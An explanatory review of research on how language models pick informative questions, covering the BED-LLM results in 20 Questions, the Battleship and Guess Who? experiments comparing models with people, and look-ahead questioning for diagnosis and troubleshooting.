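The next step removes hypotheses that contradict the conversation. The model assumes each hypothesis is true and predicts the answer to every earlier question. BED-LLM discards the hypothesis if the predicted probability of any actual answer was below 0.2. Hypotheses kept from the previous turn stay in the pool if they also fit the newest answer. If too few are left, the model generates more, for up to three rounds. BED-LLM then removes duplicates and gives the remaining hypotheses equal probability.

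This only approximates Bayes' rule, because a hypothesis that made an answer 25% likely keeps the same weight as one that made it 98% likely. Exact updating would need many more predictions from the model and would have to start from the model's own estimates of how likely each hypothesis is, which are poor.

The model then uses the surviving hypotheses to write 15 candidate questions meant to divide them into roughly equal groups. If there are too few hypotheses for this, it writes the questions from the conversation alone.

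To score a candidate, BED-LLM pairs it with each hypothesis in turn. It tells the model that this hypothesis is the hidden target, puts the question to it and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no". If pₙ is the probability of a yes under hypothesis n, and there are N hypotheses, the estimate is

EIG(q) ≈ H₂(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H₂(pₙ), where p̄ = (1/N) Σ pₙ

This is the second form of EIG from the first section, computed from the sampled hypotheses. H₂ is again the entropy of a yes/no event. The average p̄ is the overall probability of a yes, so H₂(p̄) is the uncertainty about the answer. The term after the minus sign is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the target were known. For a multiple-choice question, the entropy over all the options replaces H₂.

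Fifteen hypotheses are few for a category as large as famous people, but BED-LLM only needs enough to rank the questions correctly. Choudhury and colleagues checked this at one point in one game, where the target was the actor Saoirse Ronan. Five candidate questions ranked in the same order with 10 hypotheses as with 85, although their scores needed more hypotheses to stabilize.

BED-LLM asks the question with the highest score, adds the answer to the conversation and repeats the process. When only one hypothesis remains, it asks directly whether that is the target, and this guess counts as one of the 20 questions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which also scores up to 15 candidates at each turn, starts guessing when two hypotheses remain. At that point, naming one is at least as good as any other yes/no question, because either answer identifies the target.

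### Why an even split can teach nothing

The first section mentioned a question about thrash metal and death metal that gains about 0.01 bits. Choudhury and colleagues use it in an illustrative game where the questioner already knows that the target is a man born in the twentieth century. The hypotheses include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin, Hugh Laurie, Banksy and Elvis Presley, and these are three of the candidate questions:

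| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy if the target were known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the metal question is nearly as hard to predict as the answer about Europe, but knowing that the target was Hugh Laurie would not make it any easier to predict. Choosing questions only by the entropy of their answers would favor the metal question over the artist question, even though the artist question gains 15 times as much information.

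Methods that assume a definite answer for each hypothesis can make larger errors. Suppose only Obama, Irwin, Laurie and Banksy remain, and the question is whether the target is European. The model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.02 for Obama and Irwin and 0.98 for Laurie and Banksy. The overall probability of "yes" is one half, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. About 0.14 bits would remain if the target were known, so the question's expected information gain is about 0.86 bits.

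For the metal question, suppose the model has almost no evidence and gives a yes a probability of 0.4 for two of the men and 0.6 for the other two. The overall chance of a yes is again one half, but this time 0.97 bits would remain, so the gain is only 0.03. A method that rounds each prediction to a definite answer would treat 0.4 as a no and 0.6 as a yes, find an even split, and value both questions at a full bit. If it also used those rounded answers to rule out hypotheses, as the shopping method does, it would drop two of the four men based on probabilities close to one half.

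### Results in 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, which ranged from clothing to mythical creatures. The questioner had no access to these lists. In the main test, a separate copy of the same model answered the questions. It was given the target and only one question at a time.

*Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026), a talk by one of the paper's authors, shows results for six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5 72B. The table gives GPT-4o's success rate on animals and the six-model average on each set.

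| Method | GPT-4o, animals | Six models, animals | Six models, celebrities | Six models, things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45% | 35.8% | 28.2% | 27.0% |
| Chain of thought | 62% | 43.7% | 41.2% | 33.7% |
| Even split | 83% | 74.5% | 52.2% | 39.7% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 52.3% |

Chain of thought is still direct prompting, but the model writes out some reasoning before its question. The even-split method produces hypotheses and candidate questions the same way BED-LLM does, but scores the questions differently.

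BED-LLM had the highest success rate for every model on every set, and it more than doubled the rate of direct prompting in 10 of the 18 combinations. Choudhury and colleagues report an average gain of 37.4 percentage points, which matches the results without Mistral-Large. The average across all six models is 40.4 points. Each success rate comes from 100 games and has a standard error of up to five points, so small differences between individual results mean little, but BED-LLM's overall advantage is too large and consistent to be noise.

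Despite its faults, the even-split method accounts for about 25 of those 40 points. Most questions about an animal have clear answers, so allowing for uncertain ones makes little difference. BED-LLM's lead over even splits was largest for celebrities, at 22 points, compared with 11 for animals and 13 for things. This may be because the models' answers to questions about people were less certain.

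In the first few turns, BED-LLM's full score did about as well as a version that scored only the entropy of the answer, and it pulled ahead after roughly seven to ten turns. Good questions may take several turns to show their benefit, or they may be harder to find once few hypotheses remain. In games extended to 50 turns with Qwen2.5 72B, the other methods caught up somewhat as they solved the easier targets, but BED-LLM stayed ahead at every turn.

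### Proposing, judging and remembering

The modified versions of BED-LLM show which parts the models couldn't do without.

| Version | GPT-4o, animals | Average of all 18 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Complete BED-LLM | 93% | 70.7% |
| Scores only the entropy of the answer | 88% | 57.6% |
| Predicts targets from answers, not answers from targets | 70% | 42.2% |
| Lets the model pick the most informative candidate | 70% | 38.6% |
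| Uses the model's unfiltered beliefs | 25% | 26.8% |

When the model had to pick the most informative question from the candidates, it did worse than the formula in all 18 combinations, by 16 to 55 points. This is the clearest evidence that the models judged questions badly, because the candidates came from the same process, the hypotheses went through the same filter, and only the choice of question differed.

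The even-split rule, though only a crude count, beat the models' own judgement in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was GPT-4o on things, where the model's judgement was ahead by only two points. On average, the models also did no better when judging a set of candidates than when reasoning their way to a question without one. They averaged 38.6% with candidates and 39.5% with chain of thought, although GPT-4o on animals improved from 62% with chain of thought to 70% with candidates.

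Replacing the filtered beliefs with unfiltered ones lowered the success rate even more on average. The rate fell in every combination, by between 15 and 70 points, and in 11 of them it was lower than with direct prompting, which uses no formula to score questions.

This pattern varies more than GPT-4o's 25% on animals suggests. With unfiltered beliefs, GPT-4o still identified 52% of the celebrities, compared with 45% under direct prompting. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, did worse on all three sets when it chose the question itself than when the filter was removed.

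One transcript shows why the filter matters. Earlier answers had established that the target was male and associated with civil rights or social justice. GPT-4o-mini then listed 15 hypotheses that included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, and the filter removed both. If they had stayed, asking again whether the person was male would have seemed to split the list 13 to 2 and gain 0.57 bits, even though that question had already been answered. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o often made such mistakes too, and that they became more common as the conversation grew longer.

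The models' beliefs also clustered around a few famous names. In an example from Rainforth, the questioner had information that the target was known for contributions to the arts and not for science. In 200 separate attempts to name a person who fitted, the model produced Vincent van Gogh 93 times, Salvador Dalí 44 times and Frida Kahlo 37 times, with three other people making up the rest. Its instructions were to choose at random and avoid the most obvious celebrities.

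If a model puts about half its probability on van Gogh, the question "Is it Vincent van Gogh?" appears to split the possibilities almost evenly and yield nearly one bit of information. The question is actually close to useless when all the world's artists are still possible. BED-LLM therefore prompts the model for varied hypotheses in one batch and ignores how likely the model thinks each one is.

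In the test with unfiltered beliefs, the researchers took the questioner's best guess from its current beliefs after each turn, so contradictory beliefs could spoil the guess as well as the next question. Direct prompting also works without the filter, so some of BED-LLM's 40-point lead may come from better guessing. The comparison with the model's own choice of question avoids this problem because both versions guess from filtered beliefs. In that comparison, the formula added 32 points on average.

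The models mainly struggled to combine what they knew, whether to compare 15 questions across 15 hypotheses or to keep a dozen earlier answers in mind while naming a new hypothesis. Proposing questions was less of a problem, because every question that BED-LLM asked came from the model's own list. The models could also predict the answer to a given question for a given target, since both the filter and the score consist of many such predictions. In the tests of Huang and colleagues, Qwen3 4B lost a game by returning to excluded candidates, which fits this pattern.

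Another experiment supports this conclusion. Normally the model predicts what answer a question would get if a given hypothesis were true, without seeing the conversation. When Choudhury and colleagues let the model see the conversation while making these predictions, success rates fell in 13 of 15 combinations of model and target set, and the average drop across all 15 was 4.5 percentage points. For GPT-4o on animals, the rate fell from 93% to 86%. The conversation seems to have distorted predictions that the model could make well without it.

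The version that predicts targets from answers tests a different choice, the direction of prediction. One can ask the model "if the target is a penguin, can it fly?" or "if it can't fly, what is it?" A perfectly consistent reasoner would reach the same joint probabilities either way. Language models are not consistent in this way, and their uncertainty about a yes or no is much easier to measure and trust than their uncertainty over every possible animal. The paper gives an example from programming. A model that has seen a piece of code can give a sensible probability that the code behaves in a certain way, but its probabilities for every program that might behave that way would mean very little.

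The reverse can be true when the answers are more complicated than the hypotheses. If a user is dealing with one of three faults and describes the symptoms in their own words, inferring the fault from the description may be easier than predicting the description from the fault.

### Film recommendations

Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on film preferences, because people's tastes are harder to pin down than whether an animal is a mammal. OpenAI's o3 wrote 200 profiles, each a paragraph that fitted the film ratings of one real user in the MovieLens dataset. The answerer played a person with one of these profiles, and the questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above".

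The hypotheses in this experiment are also profiles. One of Rainforth's examples describes a fan of fast thrillers with witty dialogue who dislikes predictable plots and subtitles. Such a profile seldom determines the answer to a question, so the researchers left out the even-split method and used the version that scores only the entropy of the answer. At each turn, BED-LLM compared eight questions, using at least five profiles where possible.

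After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the answerer rated each from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the hidden profile. BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those of the other two methods, but direct prompting was often competitive. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and answerer were different models. When the same model plays both roles, the questioner's predictions about what people like may already match the answerer's, so there would be less to learn from good questions.

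These ratings come closer to the value of information than a count of bits does, because they measure the recommendations a user would receive. But they are still a language model's estimates of whether a film fits a paragraph, not ratings from people who watched the films.

### A different answerer and the running cost

BED-LLM's scores depend on predicting how the answerer will respond. That is easiest when the answerer is another copy of the same model, so the researchers repeated 20 Questions with different models asking and answering, and BED-LLM kept its lead. In an earlier version of the paper, the method that scored only the answer's entropy was hurt more by this change and often did little better than direct prompting.

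This is encouraging, but two language models probably agree with each other more than either agrees with a person. BED-LLM's filter could be a particular weakness with real users because it checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer. If a user gives one wrong answer that the model rates as unlikely for the true target, the filter will reject that target for the rest of the conversation. The noisy-answer model in the first section would only make the target less probable, and later answers could raise its probability again.

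The procedure also needs far more computation than writing one question. With 15 candidates and 15 hypotheses, scoring takes up to 225 predictions per turn, although each is only a yes or a no. These are the times for all 100 animal games with Qwen2.5 72B:

| Method | Running time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 26 minutes | 45% |
| Chain of thought | 35 minutes | 51% |
| Model picks among the candidates | 45 minutes | 61% |
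| BED-LLM | 2 hours 29 minutes | 95% |
| Even split | 2 hours 31 minutes | 87% |
| Predicts targets from answers | 41 hours 14 minutes | 68% |

BED-LLM took 5.6 times as long as direct prompting. It was no slower than the even-split method, because the term its score subtracts reuses predictions BED-LLM has already made. There is therefore little reason to use the even-split method once a system has the answer probabilities.

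Scoring questions can take much longer in other set-ups. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, reran BED-LLM on two smaller Qwen2.5 models with mixed results and found it 25 to 36 times slower than the plain model. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) points out that methods like BED-LLM leave the model unchanged, so they repeat the computation at every turn. Amortization is meant to avoid this by training the model to produce the kind of questions these methods select.

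A delay of a few seconds may not matter before an assistant starts an hour of work on a vague request, but it would be noticeable in a quick exchange.

### How far the results reach

All six models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying. Prompting them to reason added only nine points on average. The city game showed that built-in reasoning can make a much larger difference, though partly because it helps a model name the city. A 2026 model might keep track of earlier answers and compare its candidates well enough to make some parts of BED-LLM unnecessary. The results with 2024 models don't show how much an outside score would add to a newer model.

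BED-LLM also depends on the model to propose the right hypothesis and at least one good question. It averages 52% on miscellaneous things, and better scoring alone might not fix many of the failures, since the method can't identify a target that the model never proposes. Because the method looks only one question ahead, it can also miss a question that is useful mainly for setting up a better one.

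The restriction to fixed answers may matter most for an assistant. BED-LLM needs a short list of possible replies to calculate their entropy, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that open-ended questions would require an approximation because they may have infinitely many answers. But in Hutson and colleagues' guessing game, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded nearly every time when it asked open-ended questions without scoring them. When a user can explain what they want in one sentence, asking "what is this for?" may be more useful than asking the best yes/no question from a list of 15.

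## People and models compared in Battleship

The BED-LLM experiments used models from 2024 and had no human questioners. Grand and colleagues compared models with people and included GPT-5, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Asking and aiming are also separate skills in their Battleship game, so a player who asks good questions can still lose by aiming badly.

In Collaborative Battleship, two players work together to sink four ships on an 8×8 grid. Each ship is two to five tiles long and lies along a row or a column. The Captain sees only the tiles revealed so far and, on each turn, either asks a question or shoots at a tile. The Spotter sees the whole board but may answer only yes or no, since otherwise the Captain could ask for the coordinates of every ship. The Captain has 15 questions and 40 shots.

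Grand and colleagues recruited 42 people online and paired them up. Each pair played six games, 126 in total, and swapped roles between games. A hit earned 20 cents, a miss cost 10, and questions were free. Players didn't need Battleship experience, so the human results describe ordinary people in about an hour of play. Players asked an average of 8.2 questions per game, and pairs that asked more tended to shoot more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.68).

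### Running a question on many boards

To score a question such as "Does row F contain any part of a ship?", the method turns it into a short Python function that takes a board and returns true or false. It then runs the function on a sample of boards that fit the tiles revealed so far. It uses a sample because there are about a billion (2³⁰) valid boards, and running every candidate question on all of them would take too long.

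Each sampled board is weighted by its probability under the current belief. The total weight of the boards where the function returns true is the probability that the correct answer is yes. The method puts this probability into the noisy-answer formula from the first section, with an error rate of one in ten. The gain is highest, at 0.531 bits, when the function returns true on half of the boards by weight. It falls to 0.21 bits when the function returns true on only a tenth of the boards by weight, and to zero when every board gives the same answer.

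After the Spotter replies, the method updates the weights by Bayes' rule with the same error rate, so one wrong answer doesn't eliminate the true board.

### Three decisions for the Captain

An unaided model decides whether to ask a question or shoot, what to ask, and where to aim. Grand and colleagues replaced these decisions with explicit rules, both one at a time and in combination.

Structured query selection picks the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG) from up to ten that the model proposes.

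The rule for shots picks the hidden tile with the highest probability of a hit. It calculates each tile's probability without the language model, by adding up the weights of the boards that have a ship there.

The third rule decides whether to ask or shoot. It takes the best question found by the first rule and compares the chance of a hit now with the chance of a hit after hearing the answer. Grand and colleagues have the Captain ask if

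0.95 × (expected chance that the best shot hits after the answer) > (chance that the best shot hits now)

Suppose a ship is equally likely to extend left or right from a tile that was hit. Shooting without asking has a 50% chance of hitting. If the Captain first asks which side the ship is on, and 90% of answers are correct, the next shot has a 90% chance. Multiplying by 0.95 gives 85.5%, which is more than 50%, so the Captain asks. Asking helps because the Captain can use the answer to choose which tile to shoot. If the best tile already has a 95% chance or more, the Captain always shoots, because even a certain hit after asking would count as only 0.95 × 100%, or 95%.

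This is a value-of-information calculation for a single shot. But the rule chooses a question by how many bits of information it gains about the board, so it can pass over one that gains less information but would help more with the next shot.

### Better questions and better aim

The models played 54 games under each combination of rules, three on each of the 18 boards that people had played. GPT-5 was always the Spotter. These are the results for the questions, first without help and then with the question rule:

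| Captain | Questions per game, unaided | Bits per question, unaided | Questions with zero EIG, unaided | Bits per question, with rule | Questions with zero EIG, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.8% | – | – |
| Llama-4-Scout | 14.9 | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.469 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.476 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.499 | 0% |

Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, neither of which is a reasoning model, asked less informative questions than people did. In one game, Llama asked whether there was a ship in row A when the answer could give it no new information. With the question rule, it asked questions such as whether a ship in row B spanned more than two columns and started in column 2 or later. That question gained 0.53 bits, almost the maximum, though a person might find it tiresome to answer.

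The rise in EIG is unsurprising, because the rule selects for EIG. Performance in the game is a more independent test. The main measure is a targeting score, the harmonic mean of the share of shots that hit and the share of ship tiles found. A player who finds every ship but misses with half their shots scores 0.67. People averaged 0.615.

| Decisions made by rule | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
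|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Question | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Shot | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Question and shot | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
| Question, shot and whether to ask | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

For the two weaker models, better questions alone raised scores by 0.026 and 0.021, while better shots alone raised them by 0.318 and 0.277, more than ten times as much. These results suggest that poor use of the answers was a much bigger problem than poor questions, although MIT News' *Teaching AI agents to ask better questions by playing “Battleship”* (2026) describes poor questions as the chief problem for many of the models.

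Multiplying the number of questions by the average gain per question gives a rough total for each game. Unaided Llama gained about 3.6 bits from its questions, compared with 2.9 for people, yet Llama's targeting score was far lower. The question rule raised Llama's total to about 7 bits, but Llama still aimed badly. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* describes a similar failure in small models trained only to copy a good questioner's actions. On tasks where the final decision needed further inference, these models gathered much of the information but couldn't turn it into the right decision.

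The shot rule works well even without questions. A program that asked nothing and always shot at the tile most likely to contain a ship scored 0.614, almost exactly the average for people, who asked eight questions a game. People may have asked useful questions but failed to work out everything the answers implied.

This program is also a better baseline for judging questions, since it makes the same calculation about where to shoot. Adding Llama's own questions to it raises the score from 0.614 to 0.685, selecting better ones raises it to 0.741, and deciding when to ask raises it to 0.764. For GPT-4o, the corresponding scores are 0.727, 0.753 and 0.782. Questions therefore clearly help once a program makes full use of the answers, but much of their benefit comes from questions the models could already produce.

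Timing also made a small difference. Llama tended to ask all 15 questions at the start, before it had any hits to base them on. People and GPT-5 asked several early and saved some for later. The third rule made the weaker models spread out their questions too.

Grand and colleagues compared games played separately on the same boards and counted the player who sank all the ships in fewer shots as the winner. With all three rules, Llama beat people in about 82% of comparisons, up from 8% unaided. Llama never beat unaided GPT-5 without the rules, but with them it won 67% of comparisons.

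### Why the rules did little for GPT-5

Unaided GPT-5 beat people in 74% of comparisons. The question rule raised its EIG from 0.470 to 0.499 bits, but its targeting score fell from 0.716 to 0.698. When rules chose both questions and shots, its targeting score was 0.722. None of these versions was significantly better than GPT-5 on its own. Valerio Pepe, a co-author of the paper, told MIT News that GPT-5 gets "a hair better" with the methods, and that expert players are still hard for every model to beat.

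GPT-5 was already getting 89% of the maximum possible information from each question, and the rule added only about 0.2 bits over a whole game. Replacing its shots with computed ones also made no clear difference. This is strong evidence against a general claim that direct prompting produces poor questions, because a reasoning model's questions in this game were nearly as informative as those that an explicit search through its candidates could find.

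Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already use effective versions of the question and shot strategies internally. It did a lot of computation, generating about 257,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per game, compared with 40,000 for unaided Llama. Pedrozo and colleagues also found several candidate questions per turn in the reasoning of Qwen models. But GPT-5 could get the same scores by comparing imagined boards or by having learned which kinds of questions usually work, so its scores don't show which method it uses.

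Grand and colleagues tested every rule on GPT-5 except the one for deciding when to ask, which they left out because of the cost. That rule may have been the most useful one for GPT-5, which left almost half its questions unused even though they carried no penalty and didn't count as shots. When rules chose the questions and shots, GPT-5 asked 7.2 questions per game, while GPT-4o asked 11.6 and Llama 13.9. All three models then aimed the same way and gained about the same amount from each question, but GPT-5 scored lowest.

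Llama had a 67% win rate against GPT-5, but it asked 15.0 questions per game under all three rules, while GPT-5 asked 8.0. The comparison shows that an explicit calculation can make a weak model play very well, but it doesn't show that the calculation leads to better questions than GPT-5's when both models are limited to the same number. A user would probably prefer an assistant that asked eight questions to one that asked fifteen.

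Results from another guessing game suggest that newer models still don't all ask good questions. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts (2026)* tested six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, in a game that left no room for wasted questions. With 16 documents to choose from, five of the six opened by asking whether the subject was a person, in nearly the same words. But two of the models consistently opened with narrow questions that covered about a fifth of the candidates rather than half, and so lost about a quarter of a bit of information per round.

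When the sets grew to 64 documents or more, the models that gained a full bit per question sometimes did so by asking about the letters in the subject's name, which can divide a known list exactly in half. This is a clever strategy for the game, but it would rarely help an assistant find out what somebody wants.

### What the calculations cost

For all 54 games, unaided GPT-5 cost $143.83, GPT-4o with all three rules cost $50.82, and Llama cost $1.44, about 1% as much as GPT-5. These totals cover only the Captain. The Llama total prices every token at Llama's rate, so it excludes the GPT-5 Spotter. Excluding the Spotter is reasonable if a user would give the answers, but an automated system that needed GPT-5 to answer would cost much more.

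Choosing questions by rule raised GPT-5's cost to $368.24 without improving its play. Choosing shots by rule lowered the cost to $82.97 with about the same targeting score, because a simple program replaced the expensive reasoning GPT-5 had used to choose them. An explicit calculation may therefore be worth using with a strong model to save money, even when it doesn't improve the result. For GPT-4o, choosing shots by rule nearly halved the cost, from $35.06 to $18.74, and also greatly improved targeting.

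### The same rules in Guess Who?

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with Guess Who?, where the player identifies a character from traits such as hair color, glasses and facial hair. They enlarged the usual set of 24 characters to 100 and allowed eight questions followed by a single guess. The player always used all eight questions, so it needed no rule about when to ask. Each version played 60 games, and GPT-5 answered the questions.

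| Decisions made by rule | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| Question | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| Guess | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Question and guess | 72.4% | 90.0% |

Choosing questions by rule helped more here than in Battleship. When the guess was already computed, it added 17 percentage points to Llama's success rate and 23 to GPT-4o's. With 60 games per version, each rate has a standard error of up to about 6.5 points, so smaller differences, such as GPT-4o's five-point gain from a computed guess alone, could be chance, but the combined gains of 42 points for Llama and 28 for GPT-4o are too large to be.

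A likely reason for the larger benefit is that Guess Who? leaves less room for wasted turns. Identifying one of 100 characters takes 6.64 bits, and eight yes/no questions can provide at most 8. In Battleship, a miss uses only one of 40 shots and still reveals something about the board.

The models' unaided questions were also much better in Guess Who? than in Battleship. In Guess Who?, GPT-4o never asked a question with zero EIG and gained 0.454 bits per question, compared with 0.296 in Battleship. The Guess Who? prompt listed every character and their traits, whereas in Battleship the model had to work out where the ships might be. The weaker questions in Battleship may therefore be partly due to difficulty keeping track of the possibilities.

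### A complete model of the possible worlds

The method's greatest advantage in Battleship is that a programmer can write down every rule for which boards are possible. The true board is always among the valid ones, and the program can sample more boards whenever it needs them. Grand and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies depend on such a "world model", and that outside a game somebody might have to learn one from data. Yuanqi Du, a researcher who was not involved in the work, says in Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better* that the hardest part of a search is understanding the whole space of hypotheses.

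When a user asks for help planning a birthday party, nobody can list every party the user might have in mind. The list would have to include budgets, guests and family quarrels that the user hasn't mentioned, with a sensible probability for each combination. If the list is incomplete, EIG can favor a useless question, as described in the first section.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code (2026)* tries a less demanding approach in a shopping task, one that doesn't need a program to determine the answers. A language model proposes questions and estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis. This approach's questions gained more information and improved the chance of finding the customer's preferred product. As with BED-LLM, the scores depend on how well the model predicts the answers. The Guess Who? experiment falls between this approach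 and Battleship because it has a complete list of characters but uses a language model to judge which of them fit each answer.

Even in Battleship, where it is unusually easy to say what a question means, 41% of the questions people asked each other depended on earlier moves or conversation, or were vague or ambiguous. One Captain asked whether any horizontal ships were left, then "is it in either row c or e?", which makes sense only after the first question. Another asked whether the red ship was close to the green one. The Spotter said no, the researchers who labeled the answers all said yes, and the Python version of the question counted ships as close only if they touched.

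Models had more trouble than people with questions like these. When GPT-4o answered directly as the Spotter, it got 72.8% of the simple questions and 60.4% of the complex ones right, compared with 92.8% and 91.9% for people. Its accuracy rose to 95.3% and 79.4% when it wrote the question as code and reasoned step by step. A system that misreads a candidate question will also miscalculate that question's EIG, and the fixed error rate of one in ten only roughly accounts for such mistakes.

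People's wrong answers weren't always random errors. One Spotter said the orange ship was vertical when it wasn't, which led the Captain to hit the green ship. Grand and colleagues interpret this as a helpful lie. In another pair, a Captain who had missed several times after a yes accused the Spotter of lying, and the Spotter explained in the next game that the answer had been literally true. The method would treat both answers as ordinary yeses with a 10% chance of error. Grand and colleagues propose estimating each Spotter's reliability instead, but a single reliability score couldn't distinguish a careless partner from one who was trying to help.

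## Diagnosis and troubleshooting with simulated users

Diagnosis lacks Battleship's known rules, fixed assumed error rate and ten-cent penalty for a miss. Some diseases are far more common than others, patients give vague answers, tests can be expensive or harmful, and missing a dangerous disease is much worse than missing a mild one. Clinicians use the term "inference gap" for the distance between what they know about a patient and what they need to know to make a decision. Huang and colleagues point out that no available evidence can close some of these gaps.

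### A useful question that gains little information

Suppose a patient has a bad headache. The doctor thinks there is a 49% chance of a tension headache, a 49% chance of a migraine and a 2% chance of bleeding around the brain. The two harmless causes get the same treatment at home. A scan always detects a bleed, but it carries a loss of 15 units in money, delay and radiation. Sending home a patient with a bleed carries a loss of 1,000. Sending this patient home therefore has an expected loss of 20, so scanning is better, with a loss of 15.

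One question would separate tension headaches from migraines perfectly, but a patient with a bleed could give either answer. Its expected information gain is 0.98 bits, close to the one-bit maximum for a yes/no question. But the risk of a bleed stays at 2% after either answer, so the doctor still scans everyone.

The doctor could instead ask whether the pain came on suddenly. Suppose 90% of patients with a bleed say yes, and so do 20% of the others. This question gains only 0.03 bits. After a no, however, the risk of a bleed is about 0.25%, low enough to send the patient home. After a yes, it is 8.4%, and the doctor orders the scan. Since 21.4% of patients say yes, the average cost is

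0.214 × 15 + 0.786 × 0.0025 × 1,000 ≈ 5.2

The question provides about a thirtieth as much information as the other one, but it cuts the cost by about two thirds because its answer helps determine who needs the expensive test.

### Looking several answers ahead

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presented an early and influential look-ahead method. At each turn, the model writes three candidate questions and, for each one, sorts the remaining hypotheses by whether they would produce a yes or a no. For each possible answer, it then writes three follow-up questions and sorts the hypotheses again, continuing for three steps. This builds a tree of alternating questions and answers.

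Every question in the tree earns a reward for how evenly it splits the hypotheses:

R = H₂(p) / (1 + |2p − 1| / 0.4)

Here p is the share of the remaining probability on the yes side. The numerator is the question's information gain, since the method assumes that each hypothesis determines the answer. The denominator lowers the score for uneven splits. A 4:4 split scores 1, a 3:1 split scores 0.36 despite an information gain of 0.81 bits, and a 7:1 split scores 0.19 despite a gain of 0.54 bits.

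The method adds up the rewards along each path and passes the totals back to the opening question. Along the way, it weights the branches for the user's two possible answers by their probabilities and takes a plain average across the three follow-up questions the model has written. It then asks the opening question with the highest total.

For example, suppose eight faults are equally likely and the model compares two opening questions, A and B, by looking one follow-up ahead. Both questions split the faults 4:4. After either answer to A, one of the three follow-ups would split the remaining four faults 2:2, and the other two would be useless because all four faults give the same answer. After either answer to B, each of the three follow-ups would split the remaining faults 3:1.

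| Opening question | Its own reward | Rewards of the follow-ups | Total using their average | Total using the best one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

Uncertainty of Thoughts would ask B because it averages over the follow-ups, even though a questioner who asked A could ignore the two useless ones. Yet when Hu and colleagues used the best follow-up instead of the average, GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.0% to 83.1% on one medical dataset and from 67.3% to 62.6% in troubleshooting. One possible reason is that a follow-up sometimes looks best only because the model has sorted the hypotheses wrongly.

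The penalty for uneven splits can also make a method that looks ahead choose the worse opening question. In the eight-item game from the first section, the better opening question split the items 3:5. Over two questions, with the best follow-up each time, that opening scores higher than the 4:4 opening on plain information gain (1.91 bits to 1.81) but lower on the penalized reward (1.18 to 1.36). The 3:5 opening scores higher on the penalized reward only when the method looks three questions ahead. The penalty made little difference in tests with GPT-3.5, where plain information gain came within three percentage points of the penalized reward on all five datasets.

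### Results in medicine and troubleshooting

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 20 Questions, two medical datasets (DX and MedDG) and a troubleshooting dataset (FloDial). DX has 104 patients and covers five possible diseases. The researchers selected 500 MedDG conversations that ended in a clear diagnosis. FloDial covers 153 faults in cars and laptops. The questioner had five turns in the medical tasks and 20 in troubleshooting.

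GPT-4 played the patient or customer, with access to the true answer and the original conversation. The researchers checked a tenth of the records and found that about 94% of its replies in the medical tasks and 93% in troubleshooting were accurate.

The table shows success rates in percent, first with direct prompting and then with Uncertainty of Thoughts. In half of the tests, the questioner received a list of every possible disease or fault.

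| Questioner | DX, list | MedDG, list | FloDial, list | DX, no list | MedDG, no list | FloDial, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.7 → 90.4 | 60.2 → 64.3 | 28.8 → 47.1 | 26.0 → 35.6 | 25.7 → 50.6 | 11.1 → 26.1 |
| Mistral Large | 38.5 → 48.1 | 46.7 → 60.0 | 14.2 → 30.1 | 18.3 → 24.0 | 28.3 → 50.0 | 11.1 → 19.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.2 → 81.7 | 51.4 → 81.4 | 30.1 → 53.6 | 26.9 → 39.4 | 23.7 → 38.6 | 9.2 → 19.0 |
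| Claude 3 Opus | 75.0 → 81.7 | 73.3 → 79.3 | 48.4 → 56.2 | 33.7 → 45.9 | 54.3 → 61.5 | 31.4 → 35.9 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 → 97.0 | 72.3 → 88.0 | 43.7 → 67.3 | 44.2 → 49.1 | 45.7 → 67.4 | 38.4 → 43.5 |

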